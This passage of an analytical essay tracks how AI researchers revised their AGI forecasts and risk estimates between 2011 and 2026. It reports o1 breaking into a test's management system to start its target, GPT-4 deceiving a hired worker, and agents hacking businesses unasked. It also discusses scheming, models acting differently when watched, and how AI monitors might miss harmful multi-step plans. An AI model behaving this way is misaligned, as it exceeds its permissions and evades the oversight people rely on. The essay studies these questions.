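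Legg has repeated the forecast many times since. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved In 5 Years* reports that he stood by it in 2023, and ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024) reports that he did so again the following year, adding that putting AGI to practical use was decades away. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with it, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Inc. Russia reports that he later raised his estimate from 50% to 65% after a series of results that scientists obtained with AI that November, some of which had not passed independent checks.

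Legg's definition may have changed more than his forecast date. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he now forecasts "minimal AGI", which he defines as a system that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects full AGI, which could match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. In 2011 he wrote only of "human level", which he admitted was vague. If he meant full AGI, his forecast has slipped into the 2030s.

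Even with a fixed definition, each year without AGI should lower the chance of its arriving by 2028, so repeating the same probability is different from ignoring the evidence. Legg's 2011 figures leave 40 percentage points for the ten years after 2018. Spread evenly, that is 4 points a year, which puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2026 at 42%. If it hasn't come by then, 58 points remain, and only 8 of them fall in 2027 and 2028, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 drops to 8/58, or about 14%.

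Legg needed other evidence with a Bayes factor of about 6 to stay at 50%, or about 12 to reach 65%. Progress in language models could justify a change of that size. He may also have kept repeating a number he was well known for, without ever doing the calculation.

### When is it right not to move?

LeCun told The Hub that the progress was "not particularly surprising" to researchers, who had seen similar systems two or three years before the public did. If he expected it, he had a good reason not to change his mind. But in January 2022 he had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that even a "GPT-5000" trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. A year later, GPT-4 could easily answer such questions. That should have made LeCun less confident about the limits of language models, although it was not direct evidence about whether machines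 want power.

When The Hub's interviewer asked LeCun what he would need to see to become concerned, he explained why he disagreed with Hinton but didn't name anything that would change his mind. The interviewer also asked Tegmark which of the other side's arguments he found most convincing. Tegmark didn't name one, and said he was encouraged that more people had begun to take the risk seriously.

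LeCun's position and Tegmark's can both become impossible to test. LeCun can say that a well-behaved AI system shows that engineering works, and that a badly behaved one is an early version that engineers will fix. Someone on Tegmark's side can say that a well-behaved system is hiding its goals. Either side could avoid this by making predictions that could fail and saying beforehand what a failure would mean. Legg has given dates and probabilities, although a forecast close to 50% can't be badly wrong either way.

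LeCun's clearest prediction is his bet against language models, which ends in June 2028. In late 2026 the leading AI systems were still language models, with added tools and training in reasoning. LeCun said in 2023 that human-level language models would be intrinsically unsafe. If language models reach that level, he would have to take that statement back to rely on his other reasons for not worrying.

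## Gary Marcus and Douglas Hofstadter: doubters of language models who voiced concern

Researchers can think little of language models and still worry about the danger. LeCun's low opinion of them fits his low estimate of the danger, since a program that doesn't understand the world seems unlikely to take it over. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, shares that low opinion and hasn't changed his mind, but he has been asking for strict laws on language models since 2023. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, doubted for decades that computers would come near human thought in his lifetime. He became worried because he changed his mind, and said in 2023 that computers terrified him.

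### Marcus: harm from mediocre AI

Marcus has written about the limits of neural networks since 1992. In an interview with Hoffmann about his book *Taming Silicon Valley*, he said they are usually function approximators, programs that learn from examples which output goes with which input. He has long argued that these programs do well on cases close to their examples but can't be trusted on others.

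In March 2023 Marcus signed the open letter calling for a pause in AI development. He also publicly supported Hinton's warnings, which surprised some people so much that they began to speculate about what he believed. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, an essay he published that week, he replied that his beliefs "have not in fact changed". He still thought language models had little to do with AGI, and he didn't see rapid self-improvement as an immediate possibility. He was worried about "mediocre AI", unreliable systems that companies were giving to huge numbers of people and connecting to other software. One start-up had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any program. Marcus argued that the amount of harm depends less on intelligence than on power, which often depends on access, so even a fool could destroy the world if he had the nuclear codes.

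Unreliability, wide use and access multiply one another's effects, as some invented figures show. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in one task out of 100,000. A laboratory that runs 1,000 tasks a day will see a mistake about every 100 days. If 100 million people each give the model 10 tasks a day, it will make 10,000 serious mistakes a day. If it can only write text, users might catch nine out of ten, leaving 1,000. Now suppose a more reliable model makes half as many mistakes but can send emails or move money itself, and people have stopped checking its work. All 5,000 mistakes take effect, so the more reliable model does five times as much damage.

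Copies of a model also share its faults, so the damage can come all at once. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, the security specialist Schneier (2023) gave this as one reason he worried about catastrophe. He wrote that AI systems and robots are vulnerable to "class breaks", in which one flaw lets an attacker defeat every system of the same kind. He still expected to see new dangers coming long before they arrived, much as LeCun does.

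Marcus's essay is less convincing about the worst outcomes. He cites a Europol report on how language models would help criminals write fraudulent messages faster and more convincingly, a task that requires only a mediocre model. He then suggests that terrorists using such models might start a nuclear war or spread a pathogen worse than Covid, but doesn't explain how. He also cites GPT-4's deception of a hired worker, the story that Mitchell thought the press had exaggerated.

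### What he asked the Senate for

On 16 May 2023 Marcus testified before a US Senate subcommittee with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Christina Montgomery of IBM (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that some AI developers might get everyone killed, and to name two or three reforms in plain English. *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI* reports that Marcus first proposed a safety review before widespread release, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. His second proposal was an agency that would monitor systems in use and could recall faulty ones. Fox News' *Altman discusses his 'greatest fears' for AI at Senate hearing* reports that he also suggested an international research body modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

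Marcus (2023) gave more detail in *Replies to Senate Queries*, the written answers he sent in June. He proposed that a company should make a case that a system is safe before releasing it on a large scale. Outside experts would examine the case, ask for more data if needed, and weigh the risks against the benefits. Auditors would check the system again once people were using it. Companies would need licences, and their systems would mark their output so that investigators could trace harm to its source. Companies would also be responsible for harm they caused indirectly, for example if criminals used their tools to run armies of bots. Small releases for research would need little more than registration.

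These proposals don't require anyone to believe in superintelligence. The FDA reviews drug companies' trials because a pill may fail to work or have harmful side effects, and a product doesn't have to be intelligent to carry those risks. One of Marcus's examples was a chatbot that a company had offered to millions of children. It advised a user posing as a 13-year-old girl on how to deceive her parents about going away with a 31-year-old man. Stuart Russell raised a very different problem at another Senate hearing that July. He asked how people could keep power forever over entities that will eventually be more powerful than they are (Russell 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*).

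The strictest rules in Marcus's plan apply only to large releases, which leaves a gap. A model that researchers post as a free download can reach millions of people without any company deciding to deploy it widely.

### From under 1% to 3%

Marcus didn't sign the statement on extinction that Altman and many researchers signed at the end of May 2023 (CGTN, *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'*, 2023). He told the news agency AFP that he wasn't "that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now", because the scenarios weren't concrete (Jammot, *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, 2023). In the March essay he had mentioned a figure of 1%, but only as a thought experiment.

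Later in 2023, Marcus explained in *p(doom)* that he thought extinction very unlikely because killing every person on earth is very hard, even on purpose. He thought catastrophe, which he defined as an incident that kills at least 1% of the population, was much more likely. That would be about 80 million people, or ten times the share that he says Covid killed. In one of his scenarios, criminals bet against the stock market and use AI to shut down the American power grid. The US wrongly blames Russia, and the two countries go to war. He also criticised LeCun's claim that people will always set the agenda for AI, because it assumes that developers can build a machine that stays subservient, which is the point in dispute.

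In May 2025 Marcus debated Liron Shapira, a podcaster who put the risk at about 50%. Shapira's listing for the debate, *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira*, gives Marcus's figure as less than 1%. Two months later Marcus raised his estimate to "maybe 3%". In *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, he attributes the change to Elon Musk. When Musk presented xAI's model Grok 4 on 9 July, he said that he would like to be alive to see what AI did even if it turned out badly. Grok had been producing antisemitic messages, and xAI's explanation suggested to Marcus that a few small changes had caused them and that the company was working by trial and error. Musk also hoped to build billions of robots. Marcus had assumed that people could stop a malicious or reckless person in time, but he became less sure that they could stop someone as rich and well connected as Musk.

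Moving from 1% to 3% takes a Bayes factor of about 3, and moving from 0.1% to 3% takes about 31. Marcus had called extinction "vanishingly unlikely" in May, so he may have treated one bad week at one company as very strong evidence. He also thought Musk had almost no chance of getting his robots during the decade, so most of the 3% must come from later years or other reckless people, but Marcus doesn't specify a period. Like I. J. Good, he changed his view because he became more pessimistic about how people would behave, and his scenario doesn't require an especially intelligent model.

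Marcus's opinion of the technology had hardly changed by 2026. In an April article he still called AGI science fiction and said AI wasn't about to take people's jobs, according to Futurism's *AI Expert Says It's Time to Stop Freaking Out About AI*. Calling the technology "mediocre" was becoming harder to defend, though, because the best models were completing software tasks that take skilled people many hours. In May he wrote about laws again, in an article listed on Fortune's *Gary Marcus* page with a headline about the US having 1,200 AI bills and no good test for any of them. In September he rejected a warning that AI might kill everyone by 2030, and in October he still argued that companies can't be left to regulate themselves, as Moriarty (2026) reports in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*.

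### Hofstadter: a goal that seemed infinitely far away

Hofstadter won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about how a mind could arise from mindless parts. In it he guessed that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it had general intelligence. The Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *Douglas Hofstadter* summarises the prediction as saying that such a program would be able to decide that chess was boring and that it would rather write poetry. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997.

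He went on doubting in public for another 25 years. In *The Shallowness of Google Translate*, a 2018 article in *The Atlantic*, he tested the program on a sentence about a couple who own two of everything, including "his car and her car". French possessives agree with the thing owned, not the owner, so the program produced "sa voiture et sa voiture", a repetition that loses the point and that a person would have noticed. In *The Economist* in June 2022, he described nonsense questions that he and a colleague had put to GPT-3. Asked when the Golden Gate Bridge had been carried across Egypt for the second time, it answered October 2016. He concluded that GPT-3 had no idea what it was saying, and he was very sceptical that networks like it were conscious.

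*Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* transcribes part of a video interview that appeared a year later, on 29 June 2023. Hofstadter said that he grew up with rigid computers, on which one typing error ruined a program, and that he had expected it to take hundreds of years for a machine to come anywhere near a human mind. He then described the arrival of Deep Blue, the Go programs, better translation, and machines that gave sensible answers to hard questions and even wrote poetry. He called it "a very traumatic experience" when core beliefs start collapsing. He now thought that machines might soon be far more intelligent than people, and that people might understand them as little as cockroaches understand us. Part of him thought this would take 5 years, part of him thought 20, and part of him had no idea. He said it was conceivable that the machines would destroy humanity,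 but not clear that they would.

The simplicity of the networks surprised Hofstadter most. To produce each piece of text, a language model passes signals through its layers once, from first to last. Hofstadter had built his theory of the self on loops, in which a system perceives and acts on itself, and he would never have thought that deep thinking could come from a network that runs in one direction. Readers discussing the interview pointed out that there is a loop of sorts, because each piece the model writes becomes part of its input for the next one. One of them compared this to writing down your thoughts and rereading them. The reasoning models of the following year got much of their ability from doing this at length, so language models may undermine Hofstadter's theory less than he feared.

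Hofstadter's fear was also older than his public statements suggest. Melanie Mitchell, his former doctoral student, recounts in her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence* a 2014 meeting where he told a group of Google engineers that EMI, a program that composed in the style of famous composers, had terrified him. He had played a piece by EMI and a little-known piece by Chopin to an audience at a music school, and many of the teachers took the program's piece for the real one. He feared that the things he most valued in people would turn out to be easy to copy. People who read only his articles would not have known this for years, so a public reversal is not necessarily the moment when a person changed their mind.

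Even so, Hofstadter contradicted himself in public. In July 2023, 13 months after the article about GPT-3, he told the newspaper columnist David Brooks that people would soon have to grant such machines some degree of consciousness, because they were now doing the kind of thinking by analogy that he had always considered the core of intelligence. He could have been right both times, because GPT-4 was a much better model than GPT-3.

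In the same month, Hofstadter warned that it was "a deep mistake" to treat systems that know the world only through text as reliable authorities on it. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) reprints the passage. This warning is close to Marcus's complaint, and it doesn't conflict with Hofstadter's fear, which was about how fast the models were improving. In the interview he had said that they still made too many mistakes to count as more intelligent than people. He didn't propose any law. When the interviewer asked what people could learn from their earlier fear of fire, he said caution, then added that they might already have set the forest alight.

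### Doubters who want something else

Mitchell heard Hofstadter's fears firsthand and was not persuaded. In a July 2023 article in *Science*, she argued that models' high test scores may come from shortcuts or from test questions in their training data. She has kept that view as scores have risen. In 2025 she and her colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 often solved puzzles about abstract concepts with rules based on surface features, whereas people used the intended concepts. In the Munk Debate, she objected that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, but someone could agree with her and still want binding rules about those harms.

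Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, offer a more developed alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), which compares AI to electricity, a technology that took decades to change almost everything. After a method is invented, companies have to build products with it, and people have to learn to use them and reorganise their work. Factories had electric motors for decades before productivity rose much, because owners first had to redesign the buildings. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, such as in hospitals, which want proof that a system works. They therefore doubt that a power-seeking AI would get much power, because people would give it important work only after it had done well at less important work.

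Marcus's example of Grok counts against this. While he was writing about Grok's antisemitic output, the *Washington Post* reported that the US Defense Department had started using the model.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that the model is often the wrong place to stop misuse. When a model is asked to write an email telling staff to click on a link, it has no information about whether the sender is the company or a thief. An email provider can see who sent the email and where the link leads, so it is better placed to block it. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, which includes requiring licences to build powerful AI and banning models that anyone can download. Such rules get harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and they leave a few companies in control. If everyone depends on the same few models, one flaw affects everyone, which is an example of Schneier's class break.

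They prefer resilience, meaning that society should get better at withstanding harm whatever its source. Their measures include compulsory incident reporting, whistleblower protection, stronger defences against hacking and disease, and more technical experts in government. They have stood by the essay, and in September 2025 they renamed their newsletter after it. Resilience works well against fraud, where each loss is small and defenders can learn from it. It is less effective against Bengio's example of a pathogen released everywhere at once, because the first attack might kill millions before anyone had learned anything.

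### Capability and regulation are separate questions

In the table, a binding measure is a law that can stop a developer from building or widely releasing a powerful system, so rules that only require reporting don't count.

| | Supports binding measures | Opposes them |
|---|---|---|
| Expects very capable AI soon | Yoshua Bengio | Marc Andreessen |
| Doubts it | Gary Marcus | Arvind Narayanan |

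In 2023, Bengio estimated that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away. In 2024, he backed a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. Andreessen, a venture capitalist, promised in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that every child would have an endlessly knowledgeable AI tutor, and he wanted companies to be free to build AI as fast as they could.

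Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford University, belongs in the top row but not clearly in either column. Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, notes that Kaplan has suggested something like AGI may already exist. Kaplan told him that extinction by AI belongs on the same list as an alien invasion. But someone who dismisses extinction can still want strict laws against other harms, and Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, also asked him where the real risks lie. Hofstadter moved from the bottom row to the top in 2023 but did not commit to either column.

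### Is it inconsistent to fear a weak technology?

Critics sometimes say that Marcus contradicts himself when he warns about the dangers of language models, because models as poor as he thinks they are can't be very dangerous.

Marcus can doubt the technology and still worry about it, because most of the harms he describes come from its flaws, much as a car with bad brakes is dangerous because it is defective. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, he lists both his demand for regulation and his complaint that nobody can guarantee a given system will be honest or harmless, and the complaint is a reason for the demand. The demand would still be justified if he were wrong about the technology, because a safety review would matter even more for a system far more capable than he expected.

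The objection is stronger against his worst scenarios. A thief can still use a model that invents facts to defraud pensioners, because he can send a million messages and needs only a few replies. But making a new pathogen involves many steps that all have to be right, and a model that gets some of them wrong may hinder more than it helps. Marcus's low opinion of language models should therefore make him less afraid of this use of them, at least until they improve.

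His signature on the pause letter is also hard to reconcile with his argument. The letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but a pause would have done nothing about the mediocre systems that 100 million people were already using. The review he proposed to the Senate two months later fits his argument much better, since it would apply before wide release regardless of how powerful the system was.

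Other sceptics object to the warnings themselves. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that people who promise wonders from AI and those who predict extinction both advertise how powerful it is. It also quotes the linguist Emily Bender's complaint about whom the news treats as an expert. The criticism is fair when people selling AI warn of extinction, but it applies much less to a warning that AI doesn't work properly, since that is unlikely to help sell it.

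## Eliezer Yudkowsky, Matthew Barnett and Alex Turner: movements in opposite directions after 2021

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Matthew Barnett and Alex Turner had all spent years on the arguments for AI risk before ChatGPT came out. Their disagreement therefore can't be explained by not knowing the safety literature, which Field suggested is a source of some scepticism. Yudkowsky, who first became worried in the early 2000s, lost nearly all hope between 2020 and 2022. Barnett argued in 2023 that GPT-4 had made part of the problem look easier. Turner rejected many of the standard arguments in 2024, including some of his own, but in October 2026 he said AI had a one-in-three chance of killing humanity within ten years.

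### Yudkowsky loses hope

In 2018 Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, announced a new research programme, most of which it kept private. The programme aimed to find a way of building AI that didn't rely on training neural networks and whose reasoning people could follow. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who ran the institute, wrote that the project had "largely failed" and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

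The extent of Yudkowsky's pessimism became public in November 2021, when MIRI began publishing his conversations with other researchers about how hard alignment is. He called the situation "incredibly grim". Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, suggested that an AI might solve scientific problems for people without pursuing large goals of its own. Yudkowsky replied that a system able to do something nobody has managed must search for plans that overcome obstacles, and that people who try to correct it are among those obstacles. He had given Karnofsky a similar answer in 2012.

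On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*, in which he wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem. His other writing from that year is just as bleak, though readers could wonder if this post was an April Fools' joke. He proposed that people keep trying to improve the odds of survival and count each doubling of the odds as an equal success. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% would then be worth about as much as raising it from 33% to 50%, although in the first case humanity would almost certainly still die.

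*AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* followed in June, with 43 numbered points. Yudkowsky argues that people must align a dangerously capable system at the first attempt, because a failure would kill everyone. He also compares training with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but it produced people who enjoy sex and invented contraception. He concludes that training a system hard on one goal doesn't reliably give it that goal.

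Those two points are arguments and don't depend on any recent discovery. His reasons for becoming more pessimistic are easier to date:

- AI progressed faster than he had expected. In 2017 he wrote that he had lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's improvement, and GPT-3 followed in 2020. This was new evidence, but mainly about how much time was left.
- MIRI's own research failed. This was new evidence too, though only about what a small group could do with a method unlike the one the leading companies use.
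- He doubted that anyone could stop the race. He wrote in *AGI Ruin* that two years after one developer could destroy the world, five others would be able to. More companies had entered the field by then, but the claim is a forecast.

Yudkowsky later put most of his remaining hope in coordination, which he had previously doubted. In *Time* in March 2023, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with governments prepared to bomb a data centre that broke the agreement. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he and Soares published in September 2025, proposes international monitoring of anyone who owns more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024. He still wasn't optimistic about treaties, but he thought a technical solution was even less likely to arrive in time.

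The book also uses evidence that didn't exist in 2022. During a test of hacking skill in 2024, OpenAI's o1 model found that the computer it was supposed to break into wasn't running, so it got into the system that managed the test and started the computer. Yudkowsky and Soares see this as a sign that training on hard problems produces persistence. The episode is a good example of persistence, but it is weaker evidence that a model will pursue goals nobody wanted, because o1 was still working on the task it had been given.

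### What Christiano accepted and what he didn't

Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center and had helped develop the training of language models on human ratings, replied to *AGI Ruin* two weeks later in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that powerful AI systems had a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking control from people, that such systems might come soon, and that experts might not agree about the danger until it was already serious. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* gives his estimate of the chance of an AI takeover as 22%.

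Christiano agreed that nobody gets a second attempt after a takeover, but he thought Yudkowsky too readily concluded from this that people can't learn from earlier failures. Researchers can provoke deception or bad goals in a weaker system, study the result and try again. Christiano also expected AI to speed up all research, including alignment research, well before any system could overpower humanity. He thought Yudkowsky treated the failure to solve a problem quickly as a sign that nobody would solve it. If Christiano is right, MIRI's disappointment is weak evidence about what a much larger field with capable AI assistants could do.

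Much then depends on whether people can check an AI's research. *AGI Ruin* argues that they can't tell a good alignment proposal from a bad one, so a misaligned assistant could give them a plan with a flaw they would miss. Christiano thinks checking an idea is usually much easier than coming up with it. Real examples support both views. A mathematical proof is easier to check than to find, but bugs have survived for years in software that thousands of people could read.

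### The wager on the Mathematical Olympiad

In their 2021 conversations, Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a near-term event on which they would bet differently. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, and Yudkowsky expected larger jumps. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which the world's best school students have nine hours over two days to solve six problems.

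Yudkowsky gave a probability of at least 16% that an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano recorded the bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022. He put the probability below 8%, and at 4% for an AI that could solve the hardest problem. They staked no money, but Christiano wrote that Yudkowsky would earn one bit of credit if he won.

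In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 points out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, one point short of gold, but took up to three days on a single problem. A year later Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a score of 35, exactly the gold threshold, within the contest's time limits. The contest's graders marked Google's answers, while former medallists recruited by OpenAI marked OpenAI's. Yudkowsky therefore won the wager on gold, but neither system solved the sixth problem, so the result to which Christiano had given a 4% chance did not occur.

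Yudkowsky had thought the gold medal about twice as likely as Christiano had, so the result favours him by a Bayes factor of 16/8, or 2. Someone who started with even odds on which of them better understood AI progress should now give Yudkowsky about 67%. This small update is the one bit Christiano promised. Both men had thought the event would probably not happen.

Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal would lead him to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from about 25% to 40%, and his probability of a very abrupt transition from about 30% to 50%. Few of the researchers in the earlier cases had specified beforehand how a result would change their estimates. But the bet was about how fast abilities would grow, and a contest result can't show whether a system that solves olympiad problems will do what its developers intend.

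### Barnett: GPT-4 as a judge of good outcomes

In 2019 Matthew Barnett contributed to the literature on misaligned goals by proposing a simple game in which an AI collects keys and uses them to open chests. Keys are scarce during training, so collecting every key always helps. Other researchers later built the game and tested the trained AI where keys were plentiful. It kept collecting keys it had no use for, which suggests that it had learned to value the keys as well as the chests.

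In October 2023 Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that MIRI's researchers had long considered it very hard to write down what people value in a form a computer could use. Yudkowsky had illustrated this in 2007 with a machine that grants wishes. A man wants it to get his mother out of a burning building, and specifies that her body should be moved far from the building's centre. The building explodes and throws her out. He could also require that she survive, but then she might survive with terrible injuries, and he would never finish listing the conditions he needed.

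Barnett pointed out that anyone could now describe the explosion to GPT-4 and ask if it was an acceptable rescue. GPT-4 would give about the same answer as a sensible person, here and in most other ordinary cases. Developers could therefore use a language model to judge the results of another system's actions, without writing the list. He concluded that this part of alignment had turned out easier than MIRI had led people to expect, and that MIRI's researchers should say so.

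Yudkowsky and his colleague Rob Bensinger replied that they had never doubted a clever AI would understand human values. They had worried about making it act on them, a problem Yudkowsky had realized he overlooked in his early optimism. Bensinger had drawn this distinction in a 2013 essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, a decade before GPT-4. Barnett had anticipated the reply. He agreed that understanding values doesn't make a system hold them, and claimed only that people now had a usable description of those values, which they had lacked before.

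A usable description is a gain, but Bengio's objection to LeCun's guardrails also applies here, because a powerful planner might find an unusual plan that the judge wrongly approves. Barnett's evidence came from ordinary cases, in which nothing was searching for the judge's mistakes.

They also differed over what they would have predicted. As an invented example, suppose Barnett thought a model as capable as GPT-4 had a 90% chance of giving good moral judgements if alignment was fairly easy, and a 30% chance if it was very hard. The Bayes factor is then 3, and someone who started at even odds should put the probability that alignment is fairly easy at 75%. If Yudkowsky had expected good judgements 90% of the time in both cases, the factor is 1 and he had no reason to change his view. People can therefore agree about what GPT-4 does and draw different conclusions from it. A record of what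 each had expected beforehand would help to settle who was right, but the old essays are too ambiguous to provide one.

In April 2025 Barnett and two former colleagues from the research group Epoch AI founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. It started by building practice environments in which AI agents learn to do office and software jobs. The founders said that full automation would bring explosive growth and much higher living standards. Barnett's choice of work suggests that he isn't very afraid of the result, but he may just give more weight than Yudkowsky does to the benefits of getting there early. That November, he and his co-founders argued in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the central claims of Yudkowsky and Soares's book can't be tested.

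Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, both machine learning researchers, had made a broader case for optimism in *AI is easy to control* (November 2023). They put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. They argued that developers can read and change every connection in a neural network, reset it, and test it in as many situations as they like, while parents can do none of this with a child, and most children still grow up to care about other people. The comparison has two weaknesses. Developers may be able to change a trillion numbers without knowing what they do, and children are born with brains that evolution has already shaped for living with others.

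### Turner's theorems and what he came to think of them

Alex Turner had supplied some of the mathematics behind the fear that AI would seek power. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, which he and four colleagues presented in 2021, examines what a perfect agent would do if nobody knew its goal. Suppose a robot can either switch itself off or go through a door that leads to any of three other states. If the rewards for the four possible endings are chosen at random in the same way, each ending is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going through the door is best for three-quarters of the possible goals. With 99 endings behind the door, it is best for 99% of them. The paper proves versions of this for a wide range of situations in which some choices keep more options open than others.

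In his March 2024 post *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024), Turner wrote that he had misdirected thousands of hours of his work on power-seeking theorems, and he called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments". The theorems apply to agents that pursue their reward perfectly, and they count possible goals without showing which ones training produces.

He aimed the post mainly at a counting argument about scheming, where an AI behaves well during training while secretly planning to pursue another goal later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had examined the argument in a 2023 report. The argument is that an honest model needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, while a schemer could have almost any goal and behave well to avoid correction. There are therefore more possible schemers than honest models, so training seems likely to produce a schemer.

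Turner, following Belrose and Pope, replied that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. There are 100 million ways to pair two numbers below 10,000. Researchers trained a network on 992 of these sums, and the number of rules that fit those examples but differ elsewhere has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these rules get new sums wrong, but the network got them right. Training evidently favours some rules over others, so counting them doesn't predict which one the network will learn.

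The example refutes the simple count. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, agreed, but said his own argument counted settings of the network's connections, many of which may produce the same rule. Turner answered that nobody understands those settings well enough to count them. Carlsmith defended a looser version, in which the variety of goals that could lead to scheming is a reason for concern as long as nobody knows which goals training favours. The arithmetic example doesn't refute that version, but that version justifies much less confidence than Yudkowsky's.

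Turner also disputed the idea that an AI trained with rewards will want reward. Training software uses the reward to set how strongly it reinforces what the network has just done. A network rewarded for correct answers becomes more likely to give them, but it need not want the reward itself. In the comments on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a critical reviewer replied that developers design these methods to maximise reward. The reviewer argued that if a method would produce a dangerous system when it worked perfectly, it would be odd to expect the method's imperfections to make the system safe.

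In 2024 Turner still feared some dangers from AI, including agents that people set to work on huge projects, pressure on companies to automate their decisions, and misuse by governments. His main claim covered only models that learn from text and then get a light round of training on human ratings. Even a commenter who agreed with it put the chance of such a model scheming nearer 5% than 0.1%. Another asked about systems trained for a very long time to achieve results in many different settings. Someone, evidently Turner, replied that this could be "a very bad idea" because people who train for agency might well get it.

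### One in three

By October 2026 Turner had left Google DeepMind over its Pentagon contract, as he explained in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). At a summit in New Delhi that month, he put the chance that AI would kill humanity within ten years at one in three, according to NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years*. He said AI could do so without anyone instructing it to, and that the outcome depended on what people did next.

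It is unclear whether this was a rise. EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026) reports that he had already put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three in *The Guardian* on 14 September, with no period given in that passage. A takeover could leave people alive, and it could come after 2036, so the chance of extinction within ten years should be lower. He could consistently hold both figures only if he thought nearly every takeover would come soon and kill everyone. He may also have used one rough number for both questions, since he described the October figure as an intuitive judgement. He apparently published no such figure before September 2026, so it is unknown how far his estimate had moved since 2024.

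His public position did change. In 2024 he saw no good evidence that language models would become an existential risk without someone setting them a large-scale task. The danger he described in New Delhi is close to the one he had dismissed. But the models had also changed, because from late 2024 companies trained their leading models much more heavily to get results on long tasks. He had excluded that kind of training from his argument, so someone could accept everything in the 2024 post and still have become more worried by 2026.

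In New Delhi, Turner compared AI agents to gig workers who take a task and complete it however they can. He said that nobody has built AI with the understanding that engineers have of the bridges they build. Like Bengio, he worried that models may behave differently when they detect that they are being watched. A researcher at a leading laboratory had told him that people there no longer checked AI-generated work themselves and had built another AI to monitor the one that produced it.

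Two commenters on his 2024 post had already argued about that arrangement. One proposed training a copy of the original model to check every action of the working model and pass the most suspicious ones, perhaps one in a thousand, to people. This commenter reasoned that the monitor should understand whatever the working model was doing, since the two would be equally capable. The other replied that a harmful plan can be easier to make than to detect, because it can consist of many steps that each look innocent.

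Turner had also come to expect AGI soon. He told NDTV that he agreed with Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, who expected it within two to three years. He said safety researchers were raising the alarm because they were seeing agents "hack into real businesses without being asked to", a reference to events like the July break-in at Hugging Face.

In 2024 he complained that campaigners in Washington were basing proposals on unsound arguments, and he opposed laws that treated scheming as a probable outcome. But he thought it reasonable to agree in advance on decisive countermeasures to take if people ever observed an AI seeking power on its own. In 2026 he asked the leading companies to slow their largest training runs while smaller laboratories and businesses carried on. After the July break-in, he could argue that people had now observed an AI seeking power on its own. A sceptic could answer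 that the agents were taking a test of hacking skill and pursued it much too far, which is dangerous but isn't clearly power-seeking.

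## Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and others: published dates for AGI, 2020 to 2026

Most of the researchers discussed so far gave a date or a probability because an interviewer asked for one. Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland published forecasts with their calculations, and later published revisions. Cotra brought her date forward by ten years between 2020 and 2022. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later at the end of 2025, then earlier three months after that. Shane Legg, by contrast, has kept the same date since 2011. Because Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland itemised their reasons, readers can partly tell which revisions came from new evidence and which came from new opinions about what AI would need to achieve.

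### Cotra's biological anchors

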